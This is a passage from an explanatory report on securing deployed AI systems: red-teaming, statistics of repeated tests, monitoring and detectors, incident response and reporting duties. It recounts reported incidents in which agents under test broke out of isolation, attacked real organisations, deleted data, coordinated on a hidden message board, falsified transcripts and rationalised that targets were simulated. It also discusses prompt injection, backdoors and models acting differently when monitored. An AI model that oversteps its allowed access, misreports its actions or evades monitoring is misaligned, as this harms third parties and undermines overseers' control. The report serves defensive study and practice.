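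Some researchers oppose merging the two fields. They argue that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and reward schemes, and that cybersecurity's structure would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software. Their argument is convincing for an assistant connected to a mailbox, but less so for harms such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user's mental health, for which their paper recommends consulting psychologists.

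The order of testing affects the cost. Conventional security testers have mature tools for dealing with easy flaws, and they tackle those first because attackers look for them too. According to Sinha and colleagues, most AI red-teaming tools in 2025 were research code that focused on the model and often lacked regular maintenance. The company could start with a code scan and a check for exposed servers, then run an attack suite, and finally pay skilled people to look for the remaining flaws.

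### What "red teaming" can refer to

Saeri and colleagues found that the frameworks they surveyed used "red teaming" to refer to different people, activities and ways of reducing risk. They also cite earlier research that found little consensus on who should do it. A supplier could truthfully use the term for a week-long attack on its network, an automated set of jailbreaks or a public contest.

A mark for "red teaming" in a control mapping needs a short note beside it describing the test and what changed afterwards. A test of the network could support one row and a test of the model another, but neither test supports both rows.

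Security also depends on which model is tested. NIST reports that in the large contest described earlier, the more capable models were not always more resistant to attack, so a company cannot substitute a ranking of general ability for security tests.

### Why one run is not enough

A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so an email that fails to trick an assistant once may succeed on another attempt. An agent's behaviour varies even more, because one different choice early in a task can lead to different documents and tools later. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend that security tests reflect this randomness and examine behaviour on a large scale.

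CAISI's tests of agents, described earlier, showed how much repeating an attack or tailoring it to the model can raise the measured success rate. Results also vary between attempts in tests of what a model can do. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. At that rate, a tester who tried the second range only once would have had about a 70 per cent chance of concluding that the model could not complete it.

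Testers need many more runs to detect rare behaviour. In July, AISI found that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The runs covered several models, but if every run had the same chance of about 8 per cent, a tester who did five runs would miss the behaviour about 65 per cent of the time. The tester would need about 35 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

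Repeating tests is just as important after a fix. Suppose an attack on the support assistant succeeds in 6 of 10 runs before a change and 3 of 10 afterwards. The success rate appears to have halved, but even if the change had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. If the company had run the attack 100 times before the change and 100 times after, and the successes had fallen from 60 to 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

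With a limited budget, the company has to divide its runs between trying new attacks and repeating old ones. Sending one email 200 times gives a precise success rate for that email but no information about others. A sensible compromise is to try many different emails a few times each, then repeat the ones that nearly worked or would do the most damage. The company should reset the test system between runs so that a refund issued in one run doesn't affect the next.

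### AI tools that search for flaws

AI can also do some of the testing. The formal verification project described earlier found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, that the company uses to measure how well models find new vulnerabilities. But a buyer can't work out from counts of bugs and benchmark successes how many false reports staff will have to check for each real flaw.

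That ratio largely determines whether a tool is worth using. In a hypothetical case where a tool reports 100 flaws, 10 of them are real, and each report takes two hours to check, staff spend 20 hours for every real flaw. Checking is much faster if the tool supplies an input that makes the program crash, because staff can run it and confirm the crash. A report of prompt injection is harder to check, since a real attack may work in only one run out of 20.

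Reviewers also sometimes reject valid reports. In a related case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty environments used to train models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A count of "false reports" can therefore include reports of real flaws.

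### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It added a fourth in September.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had left the internet connected. Anthropic gives these accounts of what the models did.

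| Model | Action | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
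| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of an unrelated organisation | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models got in through basic flaws such as weak passwords and services that required no login. This fits Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers take the easiest route. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

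Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards in its public products, because those would have hidden what the models could do. The tests therefore depended heavily on isolation to contain the models. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on another of its models, Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. It acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked that configuration well enough to notice the open connection.

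Testing an agent's ability to attack can create a new risk, so a control mapping's entry for testing should state what has to be in place before the test begins. A mapping that lists testing and isolation in separate columns does not show that one depends on the other. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to reach the goal. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet rather than assure it that there is no connection.

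Isolation was only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September it withdrew that judgement, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and acted recklessly.

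The change came partly from repeated runs. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also reran the internal model, whose decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July report. It continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

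The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner had built all four exercises. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they kept going. Both the test environment and the model's behaviour need controls, because a sealed environment would have prevented the attacks however the model behaved, and a better-behaved model might have stopped.

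Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within its scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

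The incident at AISI shows that checking isolation is not always enough. Out-Law News reports that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access without telling them what they were forbidden to do there. Willison quotes AISI's finding that the agents' attempts failed and caused no known harm. Checking for an open connection would have found only the access the testers intended, so this test needed clear limits and live monitoring.

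For the company with the support assistant, the equivalent accident would be a test that emails real customers or issues real refunds. Before sending any attacks, the company should confirm that the test copy cannot reach the live mail and payment systems. Trying to send a harmless message and issue a one-cent refund would be enough to check this.

### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's first search gave a reassuring result for the records it covered, but it missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them while assembling records for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Those runs led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

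METR can work under very different conditions from one review to another. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only an internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. The veto still matters because readers would never see a review that the company had blocked.

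METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much greater access, including to extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material was important to its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

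In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI followed with narrower pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people work at OpenAI and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the programme appears much more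 restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Greater access lets evaluators look beyond the finished model. Until recently, outside tests often took place shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its models or responds properly to warnings. Apollo does this kind of work and benefits from demand for it, but its point about timing is sound, because testing only the finished product cannot prevent an accident during development.

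Giving evaluators access also creates new targets for thieves. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns that this access could expose trade secrets or let state-backed hackers compromise a model, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information.

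The company with the support assistant can avoid much of this risk because an outside tester does not need its real emails. It can give the tester the system prompt, the tool settings and a copy of the assistant containing invented emails, then remove access when the work ends.

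## Monitoring the system once it is in use

The company cannot test its assistant against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it also has to watch the live system. Monitoring reduces harm only if the system records the right events, something recognises an attack in the records, an alert reaches someone who can respond, and that person acts in time. If each of these four steps works nine times out of ten when the previous one has worked, all four work only about 66 per cent of the time.

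When the monitoring chain breaks, the company sees no alerts, which is also what it sees when nobody is attacking the system. It therefore has to actively check the chain for failures.

| Step | How it can fail | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The log omits the help page that misled the assistant | Pick an old refund at random and try to reconstruct why the assistant issued it |
| Recognise | The detector misses a new kind of attack | Send harmless test attacks, and check customers' complaints against past alerts |
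| Alert | The message goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends | Time how long staff take to acknowledge a test alert |
| Act | Staff misjudge the alert, or may not switch off a tool | Hold drills, and reopen a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed |

There is little agreed guidance on how to monitor AI systems in use. In a report for NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The report collects expert views and does not measure how often monitoring fails.

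### What to record

An ordinary server log shows when a request arrived, where it came from and whether the server answered. These details can all look normal even when an email has hijacked the assistant. If the company learns in June that the assistant sent one customer's order history to a stranger in April, staff will need more detailed records to find out why.

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
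|---|---|
| The system prompt and the customer's message | Whether the email contained planted instructions |
| Retrieved text | Whether the instructions came from a help page instead |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the assistant sent, and to whom |
| Permissions used | Which account the tool acted under, and whether a person approved the action |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, filter and settings | Whether the problem began with a particular change, and which other conversations it may affect |

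Several programs produce these records, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The company can give each email a number on arrival and have every program copy it into its own log, so that staff can reconstruct what happened. The record of an action should come from the mail or payment program rather than from the assistant's description of what it did, because an attacker may have influenced that description.

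### Privacy and storage

Text takes up little storage space. If a conversation and everything retrieved for it come to 80 kilobytes, a million conversations fill 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Images and recorded calls take up far more.

Privacy is the harder limit, because a full log is another copy of the correspondence the company wants to protect. Removing names may not be enough, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can still identify a user. They also note that a company may need consent to share logs containing personal data, which matters if it wants to use an outside monitoring service.

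Monitoring tools can also become targets. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The support assistant's logs should go to a separate machine that the assistant can neither read nor change.

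A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks and the records of tool calls, permissions and versions for much longer. For help pages, the log needs only the page and version number, provided the company keeps old versions. However, if the company in the example deleted full text after 30 days, it would know in June what the assistant had sent in April but might not know why the assistant had sent it.

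### Four ways to recognise an attack

A rule flags activity that meets a fixed condition, such as a third refund to one customer in a week. A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless activity. Anomaly detection compares activity with what is normal for the system, so it needs no examples of the attack. The fourth method uses another language model to read the record and judge it.

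Rules suit the support assistant well because it has few tools and the company can say exactly what each should never do. A rule about refunds works no matter how the attacker words the email. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and a general detection rate for rules would mean little because the rate depends on the specific rule.

Anomaly detection can catch unexpected problems, but only if somebody knows what normal activity looks like. For example, a sale that doubles the number of refunds could set off a false alarm. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines for normal activity.

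Researchers have published more figures for classifiers and for review by another model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity as the model runs. A probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of what is needed.

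| Detector | Target | Share caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | Prompt injection | 92.1% | 0.3% of harmless prompts | 0.21 seconds per prompt, $0.019 per 1,000 |
| Lakera Guard (classifier) | Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% of harmless prompts | 0.21 seconds per prompt |
| Reflection AI's probe | Misuse of a model for hacking | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless sessions | 0.6% less output with an extra processor, 4.8% without (64 users) |
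| Kimi K3 (general model as reviewer) | Misuse of a model for hacking | 72.7% of harmful passages | Set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions | One model call per passage |

The probe had an advantage over Kimi K3 because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. On an outside set of single requests, the probe caught 78.7 per cent, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 per cent with about half as many false alarms. General models also did worse than the two classifiers on prompt injection, catching at most 69.2 per cent, but Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harmful content, not injection.

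False-alarm rates depend heavily on the traffic. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56 per cent, about a tenth of its rate on the harder test. PIGuard's rate of 0.3 per cent is low, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues, an agent protected by PIGuard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without it. When Waibl and colleagues gave Lakera Guard harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, it flagged 81.9 per cent of them. Few customers write like that, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate on an ordinary inbox. The benchmark included no real traffic, so the company would have to measure the rate on its own emails.

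The rates also change over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes how a classifier's verdicts get worse as people use a system differently and attackers adapt, and proposes a warning signal that does not need staff to label new examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. So a detector tuned on short emails might fail once customers start attaching long documents.

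The company runs its own model, so it could build a probe, which a customer who only rents access to a model usually cannot do. But Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million labelled passages, so a small company would do better to start with rules on the tools and an existing classifier.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are attacks. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1 per cent of 999,900), so only 0.9 per cent of its alarms are real. In general, if b is the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged,

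share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Staff would need about 336 hours to check every alarm at two minutes each. Improving the detection rate barely helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would leave 99 per cent of the alarms false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

Results from a setting where the target is common can therefore mislead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) is about agents that wrongly report success, not about attacks. With each method set to flag 10 per cent of runs, a lightweight detector found 72 per cent of the false reports, while the best model reviewer found 13 per cent. Half of the detector's flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the runs contained a false report. If the target were present in only one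 run in 10,000 and the detector's error rates stayed the same, over 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

Running a second check on the flagged requests or running the detector on fewer requests can help a great deal. Suppose only 20,000 of the million requests lead to a refund or an outgoing message to a new address, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. The company could run the detector on only those 20,000 requests.

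| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all requests | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 20% of false ones | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| One detector on the 20,000 requests with consequences | 72 | 199 | 27% |

The two versions of the second check differ in whether they repeat the first detector's mistakes. An honest email that resembles an attack may fool both the first detector and the second check, particularly if both are classifiers that read the same text. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the customer's payment record, should do better. Either version misses nine more attacks than the first detector alone. The narrower scope misses 18 more, but most of these never got the assistant to do anything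 costly.

Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines both ideas. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025. A probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 cases it received. Some flagged queries may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05 per cent of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran one large classifier on all traffic. The researchers also found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, which helps to explain why the combination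 works.

Kramár and colleagues got a similar result when they passed 8 per cent of a probe's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per session. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of an agent's steps, and its errors are independent, a session of 100 steps has almost a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Buyers should ask vendors which unit a quoted rate uses.

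When attacks are rare, it is also hard to measure how many the detector misses. In the first row of the table, the nearly 990,000 unflagged requests include ten missed attacks. If staff read 1,000 of those requests at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the attacks. Planting test attacks is more practical, but it measures only how well the detector recognises attacks the company already knows about.

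### From alert to action

OpenAI's account of its July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that an organisation can recognise a problem and still fail to stop it. According to Sabin, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about a month after an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced the alert to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

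OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. In under 13 hours, OpenAI's agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. A team that checked its alerts once a day could have missed that whole escalation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's response began on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in.

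This was an internal evaluation, not a public service, and hindsight may make the June decision look worse than it was. Outsiders do not know how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly dismissed. Staff who find 99 false alarms for every real one will reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, so a high false-alarm rate also weakens the later steps of the chain. The company can reduce this problem by listing in advance the few alerts that always require someone to suspend a tool, such as an alert for a message sent to an address that no customer has used.

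Software can act faster than staff, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. But automatic action needs a low false-alarm rate. With 9,999 false alarms per million requests, a program that switched off refunds at every alarm would wrongly switch them off about once every 100 emails.

### Vulnerabilities that monitoring suits badly

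Some attacks, such as sending a customer's correspondence to a stranger, finish before anyone can respond. To stop them, the system has to check each message before the mail program sends it, which adds a delay. Alfano and colleagues measured such a delay by holding back each piece of a model's output until the probe had scored it. With 64 users and no extra processor, the median wait for the first output rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few customers would notice that delay in an email, but a large model could take much longer to review every message.

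Monitoring is more useful against slow theft. A developer may notice weight files leaving over several days, or thousands of accounts collecting answers to train a copy. Once a thief has the weights, though, the copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can't log its use. The same is true of a private copy of a public model, such as the one the support assistant uses.

A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no unusual behaviour to detect. Recording more prompts does not help until one contains the trigger, and even then the prompt may look harmless. A rule on the model's tools could still catch the result, such as a message sent to a stranger. If the company later learns that its copy of the model was corrupted, it can use its version records to identify which conversations to review. Rao and colleagues warn that a model may also behave differently when it detects monitoring,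 so a clean log is weak evidence that the model is safe.

When an intruder exploits an ordinary software flaw, logs can reveal unexpected connections or programs. An intruder who gains enough control can alter the logs, which is another reason to keep them on a separate machine. Monitoring can also help the company find excessive permissions before an attack. If the logs show that the assistant has not used a permission in six months, the company can probably remove it.

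Many prompt injection and jailbreak attempts leave text that a detector can examine, but Alhajjar and colleagues warn that existing tools have difficulty detecting many ways of exploiting AI systems. A daily review of the alerts is enough for refunds within the set limits, since the company may be able to reverse them.

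## Responding when a system has been attacked

Once an alert or a complaint points to an attack, someone has to find out whether it happened, limit the damage and repair the system. Much of the long-standing advice on doing this for ordinary software also applies to AI. The third revision of NIST's general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 (2025), is tied to the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which covers what is different about AI and leaves the general advice to guides like NIST's. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also has an AI cybersecurity playbook, which is mainly about how companies and government can work together on attacks.

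The usual order is to receive the report, confirm it, contain the damage, remove the cause, restore service, notify others and learn from what happened. In practice the steps overlap, and a company may have to notify a regulator before it knows the cause.

### Receiving a report

Customers and security researchers notice problems that a company's own monitoring misses, but they need somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems, at 36 per cent of the companies. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, 8 per cent lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI.

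Some policies that mention AI rule out particular problems. The table shows how many times the policies accepted or excluded each one.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

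Five vendors would not accept reports they could not reproduce, and two excluded problems by arguing that no direct fix was possible. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. A researcher who reports "the assistant sent me another customer's order history" is therefore more likely to have the report accepted than one who describes the same flaw as a clever prompt.

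A policy may cover AI without mentioning it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. Piao and colleagues' figures also end in August 2025. Seven companies had addressed AI vulnerabilities for the first time that year, so the 18 per cent has probably risen.

The study left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website, so it is a poor guide for firms like the one with the support assistant. That company needs a published address for security reports and someone to read them. It should also pass on reports about the model to the model's developer, because a customer cannot tell whether the company or the developer is at fault.

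### Confirming an attack that may not repeat

With ordinary software, staff usually confirm a report by repeating the steps in it. This works less well for a language model. Suppose a malicious email succeeds once in 20 tries. Staff who send it ten times to a test copy have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, so they might close a genuine report.

Responders should check the records before trying to repeat the attack. If the mail program's log shows that it sent out another customer's order history, the leak happened, whether or not anyone can repeat it. Resending the email can still help them estimate how often the attack works. CoSAI recommends keeping the model's raw output because the same input may not produce it again.

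Staff also need to preserve evidence before they change anything that could destroy it. For an AI system, this evidence can include the logs, the retrieval index and the model weights. CoSAI puts copying before containment, but copying a large index takes time, and the assistant may still be leaking correspondence. The company can switch off the mail tool first, because doing so destroys no evidence. Staff should wait until they have made the copies before they clear the assistant's memory or rebuild the server.

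Large attacks leave more records than people can read. After an AI-driven break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face staff used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Commercial models had blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so staff ran an open-weight model on the company's own machines. This also kept stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

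A model analysing the log may follow instructions planted in it, so the model should run in isolation and have no tools. Its conclusions also need checking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the same break-in, acknowledges relying heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the records. METR also found that the attacking agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Comparing an agent's transcript with logs from other systems can reveal such changes.

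### Choosing how to contain the damage

Containment means preventing further harm before anyone fully understands the cause. The main choices differ in how much ordinary work they interrupt.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What it may not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Use of stolen passwords and keys | Every program that shares the key stops working until staff replace it | An email that tricks the assistant, which will use the new key |
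| Switch off a tool | Harmful actions through that tool | Staff do the work by hand | False answers, and harm through other tools |
| Block a source | Attacks from one sender or document | Honest messages from the same source | The same attack from a new address |
| Return to an earlier model | Faults that began with the new version | Lost improvements, and perhaps old flaws again | Weaknesses that both versions share |
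| Halt the service | All further harm through the assistant | Every customer waits | An intruder who already controls the server, or misuse of data already stolen |

The right response depends on the system. CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions for an agent. It suggests isolating the suspect source for a model that looks up documents, and clearing the memory for a model that remembers past conversations.

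Rolling back to an earlier version is a standard remedy for a bad software release, but rolling back a model could easily make prompt injection worse, because newer models often resist it better. A rollback is most useful when the records show that the trouble began with the new version. It also requires the company to have kept the old model's files, system prompt and settings.

A simple calculation shows when to act before the facts are clear. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, L the loss per hour if it is real and the tool stays on, and C the hourly cost of doing without the tool. If switching the tool off would stop the loss, it is worth doing when

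q × L > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that answering emails by hand costs $60 an hour and a leak of correspondence would cost $6,000 an hour. Staff should switch off the mail tool whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 per cent. In the monitoring example, 0.9 per cent of the detector's alarms are real, so an alarm alone is not quite enough to justify switching off the tool. If a good second check raises that share to 45 per cent, staff should switch off the tool before investigating.

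Refunds are different because the payment program already limits unapproved ones to $100 a day, or about $4 an hour. Handling all refunds by hand would cost more than the fraud, so staff can leave automatic refunds on while they investigate. The limit reduces the loss and also gives staff more time to respond.

Someone needs the authority to make these decisions at any hour. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. In a small company, one person may have to be both engineer and incident commander, and waiting for legal advice before switching off a mail tool would be a mistake.

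### Removing the cause and restoring service

Staff can usually fix a flaw in the inference server by installing an update. If an attacker has replaced a help page with a false one, staff can restore the earlier version and find every conversation in which the assistant received the false one. Poisoned training data is much harder to deal with, because the developer has to retrain or replace the model.

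If a prompt injection in a customer's email tricked the model, the company can only block the route that attack used and limit what the next one could do. Its records should therefore still list prompt injection as an open vulnerability.

A repair can also change behaviour unrelated to the attack. For example, if the company adds an instruction never to discuss more than one order, the assistant may refuse to help a customer who has two orders of her own. A stricter filter or further training can have similar effects, which are harder to predict because programmers can't tell from the weights what else has changed.

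The retest should include ordinary requests. If the attack used to work once in 20 tries, it must fail about 60 times in a row before staff can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is now below 5 per cent.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring and a manager's approval at the main steps. The assistant could first draft replies for staff to send, then answer simple questions itself, and finally regain full access to the mail tool.

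### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Data protection laws apply if the support assistant leaks customers' details. Newer AI laws apply mainly to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of the breach, where feasible, to the data protection authority; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk to them is high |
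| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's data breach law | Businesses that hold certain kinds of personal data about Californians | Theft of that data in unencrypted form | 30 days after discovery, to the people affected, with limited exceptions |
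| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more exact deadlines for a first report. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. California's definition is narrower in one respect, since theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

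The same leak can therefore fall under several laws or none. If the support assistant sends an order history to a stranger, the EU's 72-hour deadline probably applies for European customers. California's breach law may not apply, because it covers only particular combinations of data, such as a name with a bank account number and the code needed to use it. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach laws and that other rules cover sectors such as health and finance. It advises organisations to consult a lawyer. The company should do so before an incident, because 72 hours leaves little time to find a lawyer afterwards.

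Other organisations may also need to know about the attack, even if the law doesn't require the company to tell them. If the company finds a flaw in a model it downloaded, the model's developer and other users face the same risk. If an attacker has stolen another firm's password, only that firm can revoke it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented response so far followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of the containment comes mostly from OpenAI.

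| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to the message board but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, saves its storage and revokes credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access by a new route and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
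| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |

In its response of 5 July, OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

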